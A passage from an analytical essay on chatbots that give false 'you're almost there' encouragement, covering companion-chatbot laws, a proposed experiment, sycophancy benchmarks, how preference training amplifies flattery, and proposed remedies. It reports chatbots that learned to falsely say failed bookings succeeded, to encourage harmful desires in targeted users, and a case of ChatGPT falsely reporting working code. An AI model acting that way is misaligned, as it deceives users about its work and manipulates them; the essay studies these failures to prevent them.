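|---|---|---|---|
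| Oregon SB 1546 | Only if it meets the three-part definition | Yes, as part of a system of affirmations | Yes |
| Washington HB 2225 | Probably, if it can sustain a relationship | Perhaps, as excessive praise or a reason not to take a break | Yes, for both of these examples |
| Idaho's act | Yes | Unlikely, since it is not like points | Yes |
| California SB 1119 | Probably, if it can meet social needs | Perhaps, as disproportionate flattery or a reason not to take a break | No |

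Oregon's rule best fits what the assistant says, but it may not cover the assistant itself. Idaho's does cover the assistant, though probably not what it says. Washington's could cover both, but it is about emotional relationships, so it fits help with a bug poorly. California's is the most promising of the four, especially if the assistant adds "don't stop now". A plain "you're almost there" is harder to classify because it describes the program's state and doesn't exactly praise the child.

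None of these clauses on rewards and praise depends directly on whether the encouragement is true. In Oregon, an accurate progress claim could count as an affirmation, and a false one could fall outside the rule if it isn't part of a system. Oregon separately requires measures against material misrepresentations to minors, but only about the companion's identity, capabilities or training data, or about whether its output is artificial. "I can definitely fix this next time" might be a false claim about the companion's capabilities, but "Your program is nearly working" is about the program, so it seems to fall outside this requirement.

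The rules also do little for adults and would not have protected Allan Brooks. The main exception is in SB 1119, which lets operators either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that chose the second option would have to limit flattery for adults too.

### Proving purpose when a model has been trained

Oregon's clause leaves some doubt about whose purpose counts. The operator must prevent the companion from delivering affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior", and read literally, that could mean the companion's purpose. A court would have trouble establishing that a language model had a purpose, and would more likely consider what the company wanted. Idaho avoids this problem by making the operator's intent the test.

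The easiest case would be a system prompt that told the chatbot to keep children talking by assuring them that they were close to success, because the written instruction would make the company's purpose plain. Universal's second step was similar, since someone had written software that favoured near misses and an inspector could find it.

When the behaviour comes from training, there may be no such instruction. Chai's reward model learned to give higher scores to replies after which users kept talking. If a company trained a children's companion this way and it began to say "almost there" constantly, a lawyer could argue that the training signal showed a purpose of maximising the time children spent with the companion. The company could answer that it never chose those words, but that seems weak under Oregon's law, because a company that rewards whatever keeps children talking has that purpose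 even if it doesn't know which phrases will achieve it.

A company's purpose is harder to show when it trains a chatbot on user ratings. A company that uses thumbs-up reactions can say it wanted satisfied users, and this may be true even if the chatbot learns to give false encouragement. Meta's chatbot said goodbye more often after researchers trained it on heart emojis, though they had not intended this. Training might also accidentally produce progress claims that keep children chatting for hours. SB 1119 could still apply if the claims amounted to flattery or discouraged breaks, because the operator must take reasonable measures whether or not it intended the behavior.

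A company's choice of which model to release may be better evidence of its purpose than how it trained the model. OpenAI reportedly preferred the GPT-4o version that brought users back more often, but this doesn't prove that it aimed to maximise the time they spent, since people also return to a chatbot because it is useful. If a company's tests showed that false claims of progress were lengthening children's sessions, however, and it kept the model for that reason, it could no longer call the effect accidental.

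## How to test chatbots for a near-miss effect

To find out whether "you're almost there" keeps people working on a hopeless task, researchers would need to vary what a chatbot says after the same failure and record what people do next. No known study has done this, so the experiment below is a proposal. The existing evidence is indirect. Studies of programmers show that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, and benchmarks score related chatbot behaviour, such as flattery.

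### The proposed experiment

Each participant would work with a chatbot on three short coding tasks, with 20 minutes for each. In each attempt, they would ask the chatbot for a fix and run it against hidden tests, which would take about a minute. On two of the tasks, each fix would have a one-in-three chance of working. The other task would be impossible because its hidden tests contradict each other. The tasks would come in random order, and participants would know only that some might be impossible.

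Solving a task would pay £2. People who gave up or finished early could spend the rest of the 20 minutes copying text from pictures for 20p a minute. This would give them a reason to stop.

The experiment would have six steps:

1. Everyone practises on easy tasks. For half the participants, every third fix works. For the other half, each fix has a one-in-three chance of working, so good replies are just as common but unpredictable.
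2. A computer randomly assigns each person one of three messages, which the chatbot gives after every failed attempt from then on.
3. Participants work on the three tasks. The main outcome is how many attempts they make on the impossible task before giving up.
4. After some of the failures, they rate how pleasant the last attempt was (liking), how much they want to try again (wanting) and how likely the next attempt is to work.
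5. The next day, they can come back for an optional 20-minute session and choose between the unsolved task, a new task and copying text.
6. The researchers explain the experiment and ask whether participants regret the time they spent on the impossible task.

In the fifth step, choosing the unsolved task would be stronger evidence than simply returning, since people may return for the pay. To see whether liking and wanting diverge with long use, researchers would need repeated ratings, as in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

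| Group | The chatbot's message after a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| "Almost" | That didn't work, but you're almost there. |
| Neutral | That didn't work, and the tests still fail. |
| Accurate estimate | That didn't work. At this stage, about 12% of next attempts succeed. |

The messages should be equally friendly across groups, or the experiment would partly measure the effect of warmth. In the first group, "almost" follows every failure, so it doesn't help predict the result of the next attempt. This avoids the flaw in the Côté experiment, where near misses predicted wins.

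The third message is harder to write. The true chance of solving an impossible task is zero, and saying so would end the experiment. But the chatbot can truthfully give the success rate for all tasks at the same stage. After k failures, that rate is:

P(next attempt works) = (1/3) × (2/3)^(k+1) / ((2/3)^(k+1) + 1/3)

The rate falls because each failure makes it more likely that the task is the impossible one.

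| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 6 | 5% |
| 10 | 1% |

An attempt costs 20p in lost pay and could win £2, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 10%. Someone who knew the odds and cared only about money would make a fourth attempt but not a fifth. People who enjoy puzzles might reasonably go on longer, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups.

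### Near-miss effect or sensible persistence

The main sign of a near-miss effect would be that the "almost" group makes more attempts than the neutral group. Both groups face the same tasks, odds and pay, so none of these could explain the difference.

However, people might keep working after a chatbot says "almost" because they falsely believe they are close to success. If the chatbot is usually reliable, they have good reason to believe it and may be acting sensibly on bad information. Accurate messages should then solve the problem. But if "almost" prolonged work without making people more optimistic, the effect would be more like the urge that gamblers report after a near miss, and correcting people's beliefs might not help.

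| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Almost" group makes more attempts and expects success more | A near-miss effect caused by a false belief |
| "Almost" group makes more attempts but expects success no more | A near-miss effect that beliefs don't explain |
| "Almost" and neutral groups make equally many attempts, and people with accurate estimates stop after about four | Sensible persistence |
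| Everyone makes more attempts after unpredictable practice | Slowness to notice that the fixes have stopped working |

People's ratings of their chances may be too crude to separate the first two results, so a fourth group could hear "you're almost there" together with the accurate estimate. If this group made more attempts than people who heard the estimate alone, a false belief about the odds would be an unlikely cause. Asking people to rate their chances might also prompt them to quit, so the researchers should ask only a random half of each group.

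People should keep trying longer after practice with unpredictable successes, even without a slot-machine effect. If every third fix worked during practice, three failures in a row show that something has changed. If each fix instead had a one-in-three chance of working, a run of failures doesn't become less than 5% likely until the eighth. A difference in persistence would be more informative if it also appeared among people given accurate estimates of the odds, since they would have less need to work them out from experience.

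### How many people it would take

The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose that after each failure, 10% of the people still working in the neutral group quit, compared with 8% in the "almost" group. The ratio of the two quitting rates, called the hazard ratio, is 0.8. With no time limit, the neutral group would make 10 attempts on average and the "almost" group 12.5.

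For two equal groups with D quits in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√D. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero:

D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 630

The formula counts quits because people who are still working when time runs out provide less information. Comparing "almost" with neutral takes 630 quits, so three equal groups need about 945 quits in total. At the quitting rates above, roughly 15% of people would still be working after 20 attempts, so about 1,120 people would have to start the impossible task. If another 10% left before reaching it, researchers would need to recruit about 1,240. If 40% left early, as in the experiment by Pisklak and colleagues, they would need about 1,860.

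Smaller effects quickly become expensive to detect. A quitting rate only 10% lower would take about 2,800 quits.

Testing whether "almost" has more effect after unpredictable practice would also require a large sample. If the hazard ratio were 20% lower after unpredictable practice than after regular practice, detecting the difference would take about 2,520 quits in the "almost" and neutral groups, four times as many as the main comparison needs.

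### Lopsided data and people who never quit

Most people would probably give up fairly soon, while a few would go on for a long time. Pisklak and colleagues found this pattern and used logarithms to make their data more symmetrical, which reduced the skewness (zero for symmetrical data) from 2.59 to 0.82. Standard methods for comparing quitting rates don't need this step, because they use only the order in which people quit. If everyone else has stopped by the 15th attempt, the result is the same whether the last person stops at the 16th or the 19th.

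For people still working after 20 minutes, the researchers would know only that they hadn't quit by then. Recording them as quitting at that point would underestimate their persistence. Leaving them out would be worse, because it would remove the most persistent people, perhaps mostly from the "almost" group. Medical researchers use survival analysis when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Here, it would count these people as still working up to the time limit and assume nothing about what they would have done afterwards.

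A single hazard ratio could also hide an effect that changes over time. Being told "almost" might encourage people after the first few failures but annoy them after the tenth, and the two effects could cancel out. The researchers should also plot the share of each group still working after each failure, and compare the groups' average number of attempts within the 20 minutes.

If the impossible task comes second or third, the messages could affect who reaches it. As a check, the researchers could repeat the comparison using only the participants who got the impossible task first (a third of the total).

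### Ethics

The chatbot would tell the "almost" group something false, which might waste up to 20 minutes of their time. The researchers could reduce the harm by warning everyone at the start that the chatbot may be wrong about their progress. This might weaken the effect, but chatbot companies give users similar warnings. Afterwards, the researchers could pay participants what they would have earned by copying text during the time they spent on the impossible task, so that nobody lost money by believing the chatbot.

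To measure who comes back, the researchers have to wait a day before telling people that the task was impossible. They should close the tasks overnight so that nobody spends the evening on them, and explain the experiment to everyone the next day, whether or not they return. They should probably exclude people with a gambling problem or a recent manic episode, though they would then learn little about some of the people whom false encouragement might harm most.

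Researchers could also run the experiment without deception. If a program passes nine of its ten tests, the chatbot could tell one group that nine tests pass and another that one test still fails. Both statements are true, but the first makes success sound closer. This would test whether wording affects persistence, though not whether false claims do.

### Why felt progress needs an objective check

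Programmers often get something like a near miss when they use AI. In the *Developer Survey 2025* by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% of 31,476 people said they had been frustrated by "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". In answer to the same question, 45% complained that debugging AI-generated code takes more time.

Code that is almost right can be an informative near miss, since it may need only one correction. The survey asked which problems people had encountered, not how often, so it doesn't show that most AI-generated code is almost right. It also didn't ask whether such code kept people working longer. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part, so they may not be typical of programmers.

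In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier, when the answer options were different. The most popular answer, chosen by 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A claim that the next fix will work is much harder to verify than a finished fix, which a programmer can run.

People can also be wrong about how much progress they have made. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers first listed the tasks, and METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI on each one.

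| Effect of AI on the time tasks took | Change |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers believed that AI had cut the time to about 80. They misjudged the overall effect even though they had recorded the time for each task themselves. The trial doesn't show that encouragement caused the mistake, because nobody varied what the AI said about progress.

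The slowdown is out of date, since the programmers in the first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first. With AI, those ten were 18% faster and the other 47 were 4% faster, but both margins of error included no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

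Asking people how much AI helps them would avoid this problem but bring back the original one. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent believed AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR warns that such answers may not match reality.

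METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that better suits a study of progress claims. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot can't show how fast people would have been without AI, but nobody had to work without it, and the program's running time measured success objectively. The proposed experiment has the same advantages, because everyone uses a chatbot and hidden tests check whether a fix works.

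### Comparing progress claims with success rates

Researchers can check the accuracy of a chatbot's progress claims without recruiting users. They would give the model many coding tasks with automatic tests, record its message to a simulated user after each failure, and then run another attempt to see whether it succeeds. The results might look like this invented example.

| What the chatbot said after a failure | Number of failures | Next attempt worked |
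|---|---|---|
| Success was close | 400 | 100 (25%) |
| The attempt had failed, with no claim of progress | 600 | 120 (20%) |

The gap is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the claims may carry no information. With ten times as many failures, the same gap would be clear evidence that they carry some.

An informative claim can still mislead people about their chance of success. A claim is calibrated when the chance it conveys matches how often success follows. If people take "you're almost there" to mean a 70% chance of success, and the next attempt works 25% of the time, the phrase exaggerates by 45 percentage points. "Almost there" contains no number, so researchers would have to ask a sample of people what chance they think it implies. Some may take it to mean success within the next few attempts, so the test should also measure success over three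 or five attempts.

The share of tests a program passes is a poor substitute for the success rate. A program that passes nine of ten tests may need either one more line of code or a complete redesign to pass the last one.

A simpler check is to give the chatbot impossible tasks, so that any claim that success is close is false. A chatbot that can't detect that a task is impossible will sometimes make such a claim, but it should do so less often as failures accumulate. If "almost there" appears as often after ten failures as after one, the chatbot's encouragement doesn't reflect the evidence from those failures.

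The researchers could also keep the failed program the same and change only what the simulated user says. In one version, the user asks what to try next, and in the other, talks about giving up. If the chatbot claims progress more often in the second version, its claims depend partly on the user's mood. This could mean that training rewarded the chatbot for keeping people talking, though a chatbot trained to comfort people might do the same.

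These tests should include the apps people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some in ChatGPT and some through the API that developers use. The results differed greatly between the two settings. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. Conversations with nearly the same overall score could also develop very differently from turn to turn, so a test should report how often progress claims appear after each failure as well as on average.

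### What existing benchmarks score

Several benchmarks measure behaviour that might keep people talking, but none of the three best known compares chatbots' claims of progress with success rates. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour, and used other language models to judge the replies. Its "user retention" category covers attempts to befriend the user, such as answering as if the chatbot were human, rather than near-miss effects. The judges found such attempts in 77% of replies to the relevant prompts, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

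These figures don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to provoke it. They also don't show whether it keeps users talking. DarkBench scores a single reply to each prompt, so it can't measure how a chatbot behaves over repeated failures. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 prompts to test how chatbots respond to people seeking companionship. It classed replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral, and reinforcement was much more common in all four models. *Beyond Small Talk* (October 2026) applies INTIMA's measures to conversations in which simulated users reveal personal information. One of these measures, "Retention/Engagement", scores replies to personal disclosures, not to failed attempts.

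The study also replaced INTIMA's single judge with three, who rated each behaviour as low, medium or high. All three gave different ratings in about 1.6% of cases, compared with the 22% expected by chance. A test of progress claims would need a similar check, because judges may disagree about whether "this is looking promising" means success is close.

Sam Paech's *Spiral-Bench* is a better starting point because it follows whole conversations. One language model plays a suggestible user, and another labels protective and risky behaviour in the chatbot's replies. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the test has 30 conversations of 20 turns each, in which the simulated user may pursue a conspiracy theory or a wild idea. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, The Decoder reported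 scores above 86 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

The score can depend heavily on the simulated user. *AI Induced Psychosis*, an investigation posted on the Alignment Forum, found that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well with a different set of simulated users. A test of progress claims should therefore include several kinds of user, such as an experienced programmer who questions each fix and a beginner who trusts the chatbot completely.

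Spiral-Bench also can't measure whether encouragement is accurate, because a conspiracy theory has no success rate to compare it with. Researchers could keep its long conversations and simulated users but replace the wild ideas with coding tasks, some of them impossible. They could then count how often the chatbot told each user that success was close, and how often success actually was close.

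## What preference training would have to avoid

Training can teach a chatbot to exaggerate progress even if nobody at the company wants it to. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how. No known study has counted a chatbot's progress claims before and after preference training, so the evidence is indirect and comes from research on flattery and deception.

### How a false "almost there" could spread

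Suppose a user's program has just failed again, and a chatbot can either say plainly that the fix didn't work or add "you're almost there", which is false. Raters find the two replies equally helpful. After the plain reply, 40% of users try again, and after "almost there", 60% do. Before training, the chatbot says "almost there" 10% of the time.

The company wants people to find its chatbot worth using, so it adds one point to a reply's reward whenever the user continues. On average, "almost there" now earns 0.2 points more than the plain reply. Training pushes the chatbot towards higher rewards but also penalises it for drifting from the original model. A number called β sets the strength of this penalty. The best trade-off between the two is:

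new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

If β is 0.1, the odds of "almost there" rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, from 0.11 to 0.82. Its share therefore rises from 10% to 45%.

| What the reward counts | Lead of "almost there" | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, with no preference between the replies | 0 | 10% |
| Ratings, with a slight preference for "almost there" | 0.05 | 15% |
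| Continuing, with no preference in the ratings | 0.20 | 45% |
| Continuing and a slight preference | 0.25 | 58% |

Even without an engagement signal, a slight preference among raters makes the false claim 1.5 times as common. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.05 means that about 51% of raters chose "almost there".

This reward doesn't depend on whether the program is nearly working, so training would reinforce a false "almost there" as quickly as a true one that had the same effect on users.

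Doubling β reduces the 45% to 23%, and halving it raises the figure to 86%. The example therefore shows that a small advantage can grow, but it can't predict how often a real chatbot would exaggerate.

### When raters' preferences lead to flattery

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula to analyze flattery mathematically. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. The paper defines sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a user's false belief, and shows that gentle training increases it if replies that agree with the belief earn higher rewards on average than replies that correct it.

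A majority of raters preferring flattery is not enough to cause this, because the reward model also reflects how strongly they prefer it. Suppose the flattering reply wins 55% of the votes in nine comparisons but only 5% in a tenth. The average of the log-odds is:

(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 ≈ −0.11

The reward model would score honest replies higher here, although flattering ones won nine comparisons out of ten. Raters' strong objections to a few harmful replies can outweigh a mild liking for pleasant ones.

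Harder training can reverse the result, because it favours the highest-scoring replies over the typical ones. Suppose every honest reply scores 0.1, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0 and the tenth scores 0.5. Flattery then scores worse on average. With β at 1, flattery's share of replies falls from 10% to 9.7%. Training harder, with β at 0.1, raises it to 39%, and almost all of those flattering replies are the ones that score 0.5. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect flattery to become less common.

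Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the chatbot's first one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the chosen one was sycophantic more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Preference training can therefore push away from flattery, as it did on most of these questions. But a model was still more sycophantic overall after full preference training than before it.

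A reward model might be worse at judging claims about progress than answers to trivia questions. It may have learned the right answer to a factual question, but not whether a particular user's program is nearly working.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users are riskier to train on than ratings from paid strangers, particularly when the user badly wants the program to work.

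*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because agreement and quality are too hard to tell apart in a simple choice between two replies. The mathematical analysis partly supports this, because the bias remains even when it assumes unlimited data. But the reward models favoured correction on most questions, so comparisons can teach honesty when raters recognise the mistake. If raters ran the program before choosing, their comparisons might well teach honesty about progress too.

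### Training on simulated users

A reply that the original chatbot almost never gives spreads slowly at first. In the invented example, a starting share of 0.1% would rise to only 0.7% after one round of training. But companies retrain their chatbots repeatedly. If each round penalised only the drift since the previous round, the share would reach 5% after the second round, 29% after the third and 75% after the fourth.

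An older paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), found that bad behaviour can emerge within a few rounds of training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected more, and trained it again.

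In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to talk them out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong. It was rewarded for approval, and nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. ChatGPT similarly told Allan Brooks that his failed encryption programs had worked, although the cause of that false report is unknown.

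In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else proper advice. It identified the 2% from background details about their character. Similarly, a coding assistant could learn to tell beginners that they are almost there while staying accurate with experts, who would notice false encouragement.

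These results show what training on approval can do, but not how often it does so in practice. No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the rules for the simulated feedback, some of which they call unrealistic. Most conversations lasted one or two turns. Training on longer ones was unstable, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot would learn to keep someone at a hopeless task for hours. Williams and colleagues do cite research by Wen and colleagues that used human raters. In that research, preference training led models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

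### Leaving engagement out of the reward

The most obvious remedy is to stop rewarding replies for keeping people talking. In the invented example, this reduces the share of false claims from 45% to 10%, or to 15% if raters slightly prefer false claims. This remedy wouldn't have prevented the false bookings, because that chatbot was trained on approval.

A company that avoids training on user behavior loses some useful information. People do abandon chatbots that waste their time, and Chai found that training against replies users rejected also brought more users back. Paid annotators are the main alternative, but they don't have to use the resulting chatbot.

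Engagement can also influence a model after training if the company favours the version that brings the most users back, as OpenAI reportedly did with its GPT-4o update. To remove that influence completely, a company would have to exclude engagement from release decisions as well as from the reward.

### Scoring progress claims for accuracy

A company could instead penalise progress claims that turn out to be wrong. Suppose "you're almost there" conveys an 80% chance that the next attempt will work, and the true chance is 10%. A penalty of half the squared error is:

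0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1)² = 0.245

This outweighs the 0.2 points the claim gains by keeping people going. The claim's total disadvantage is 0.045 points, so its share falls to about 7%, below where it started.

The company doesn't need to know the true chance of success, because it can record whether the next attempt worked, as 1 or 0. If a claim conveys a chance p and the true chance is q, the average squared error is:

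(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on what the chatbot says, so the average penalty is smallest when p equals q. A chatbot trained on enough outcomes would learn to make accurate claims, provided nothing else in the reward favoured exaggeration.

If the engagement signal remains, though, it favours exaggeration. Suppose the share of users who continue rises steadily from 40% when the chatbot conveys a 10% chance to 60% when it conveys 80%. The most rewarding claim then conveys a chance of about 39%, such as "we're getting somewhere", rather than the truth or "almost there". The penalty makes the exaggeration smaller but harder to notice. Making the penalty ten times heavier would reduce the exaggeration to about three percentage points.

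Accuracy scoring works best for tasks with an automatic test. Nobody can quickly check whether a novel is nearly finished or a theory of physics is nearly right. Even for code, the company must decide what probability of success each phrase about progress implies. A chatbot could also avoid the penalty for inaccuracy by never commenting on progress, and users would then lose accurate encouragement as well.

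Shapira and colleagues propose a gentler correction for sycophancy, a penalty just large enough to stop training from increasing it. In the example with two replies, a penalty of 0.2 points would bring the share of false claims back from 45% to 10%. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing that increase. But it leaves the original 10% in place, and they haven't tested it in training. The method also requires a program that reliably detects the unwanted behaviour, and they warn that a chatbot may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

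### Waiting for later ratings

Ratings collected weeks later may reflect a chatbot's value better than ratings given on the spot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found warm chatbots more engaging at first, but much of that lead faded. If that lead counts as a reward of 0.11 at first and 0.04 after a month, then under the formula above, training would raise a warm style's share from 10% to 25% with the early ratings and to 14% with the late ones. Waiting would therefore remove much, but not all, of the warm style's exaggerated appeal.

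Delaying ratings might help more with false claims than with warmth. A user wrongly told that a trip has been booked may give a thumbs-up immediately, but not after arriving at the airport. A user who hears "almost there" on Monday will know by Friday whether the program works.

Later ratings are slow to collect and hard to connect to a particular reply, since a user may have received hundreds by then. Users who gave up in frustration may also be the least likely to give ratings, so the ratings could come mainly from satisfied users.

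Later ratings also carry a risk, because a chatbot rewarded for what people think next month has a month to influence their opinion. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long conversations improve. Later ratings are therefore safer when combined with a check on the result, such as whether the program passed its tests.

### Rewarding advice to stop

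None of these changes rewards a chatbot for telling someone to give up. A company could reward that advice when it is right. With the pay and prize in the proposed coding experiment, giving up is right whenever the next attempt has less than a 10% chance of working.

Advice to stop is hard to evaluate because a user who follows it never finds out whether the next attempt would have worked. For coding tasks, training could test the advice by letting the chatbot make further attempts on a copy of the program after advising the user to stop. These attempts take computing time and may not match what the user would have tried.

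Even an accurate chatbot would sometimes be wrong. Suppose 300 people are stuck, 100 of them on impossible tasks, and the chatbot judges nine tasks in ten correctly. It would rightly tell 90 people to stop, but it would also tell 20 others to give up on tasks they could have solved. Almost a fifth of those told to stop would have received bad advice.

The reward could also teach the chatbot to advise stopping too readily, since that takes less work than finding a difficult bug. A sensible reward would penalise premature advice to stop as well as false hope. The chatbot could instead recommend a different approach or a person to ask, which would spare the user another hopeless attempt without ending the project.

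### Checking after release

After release, companies could search conversations for claims of progress that proved false. Random samples can miss behaviour that affects few people. If 2% of users receive false encouragement, a sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Average accuracy would also look high, because a chatbot that misled all of those users would still be accurate with the other 98%.

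In the experiment with simulated users, standard tests often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. The trained chatbots often scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When another language model filtered out bad conversations before training, the booking chatbot stopped claiming success and learned to steer people away from booking instead.

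Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those used in training, where the rewarded behaviour is most likely to appear. Usually only the company has these, so outside auditors would need access to them. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning may not help much, because in the experiment the chatbot usually justified harmful replies as good for the user.

An audit after release also comes too late for the people already misled, and it requires a person or program to read private conversations. It is useful for checking the other remedies but is a poor substitute for them.

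### What OpenAI's rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) forbids its models to pursue goals of their own, including revenue for the company. This rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should explain that the free plan may be enough.

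The list of forbidden goals doesn't mention time spent in ChatGPT. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same rule as a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI updated the Spec in between (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025), so the wording may have changed.

The company can honour that commitment only if it can tell beneficial time from the rest, which an engagement signal can't do.

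OpenAI wants its models to act as a "firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. The rules on uncertainty in its Model Spec apply more directly to claims about progress. A model should express doubt whenever doing so would affect what the user does, and a confident wrong answer ranks below every alternative, including no answer. Telling a user "you're almost there" without evidence would break both rules.

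By default, though, models should express doubt in words and give percentages only when asked. That makes replies more natural but claims about progress harder to score. "I think this might work" could mean a 30% chance to one user and a 70% chance to another.

Under a separate guideline, the model should briefly mention when a conversation seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, then respect the user's decision. This could apply to someone spending a fifth evening on a hopeless idea. But guidelines are the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, and context can override them without an explicit request, so the model might not mention the conflict if the user is obviously enthusiastic.

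The Spec also discourages giving up too soon. In an example with a difficult maths problem, OpenAI counts both "This question is too hard for me" and a confident wrong solution as violations. It treats a reply that admits two failed approaches and offers to keep trying as only a minor issue. That seems right for a solvable problem, but if the problem is impossible, the offer could keep the user waiting for an answer that will never come.

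Rules like these describe how a model should behave, not how the company should train it. In the invented example, the chatbot has no goal of prolonging conversations, and the false claims spread because of how the company calculated the reward. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests OpenAI has released for how well its models follow the Spec. The tests cover as many rules as possible with a small number of examples each, so they are better at finding common failures than ones that affect a few vulnerable users.

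### Encouragement that helps

A chatbot that never encouraged anyone would also fail its users, because "keep going" can be good advice for someone about to quit. Beginners often take one error as proof that they can't program. Suppose each attempt at a task has a one-in-three chance of working, independently of the others. Someone who quits after one attempt has a 33% chance of success, while someone willing to make five has an 87% chance.

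Accuracy scoring allows warranted encouragement and penalizes false discouragement as much as false hope. If the next attempt has an 80% chance of working, a chatbot that conveys 80% incurs no penalty. One that conveys 10% loses 0.245 points, the same as a chatbot that conveys 80% when the chance is 10%.

Some false encouragement may still do good. A student with a 30% chance of succeeding on the next attempt might give up if told that number, but keep going and eventually succeed if told "almost there". Accuracy scoring would penalise the reply that helped. But a true statement would often be encouraging too. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of succeeding within five is 83%, and the chatbot can say that most people solve this kind of problem after a few tries. It can also point out what the failed attempt ruled out.

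That leaves people who would keep going only if the chatbot told them something false. Some of them would succeed and others would lose weeks, as Brooks did, and a chatbot that can't tell who will succeed has no good basis for misleading them. A company might accept the risk for a short homework exercise, where a wasted attempt takes a few minutes, but the argument for misleading people weakens as they stand to lose more time.

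Longer conversations can also be good for learners. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints instead of solutions. When a student asks for the full answer, the tutor suggests working through it together and asks for the first step. Withholding the answer makes the conversation longer. A rule against prolonging chats would forbid this, but rewarding every extra turn would encourage the tutor to keep giving hints after the student had understood. The better measure is whether the student can solve the next problem alone.
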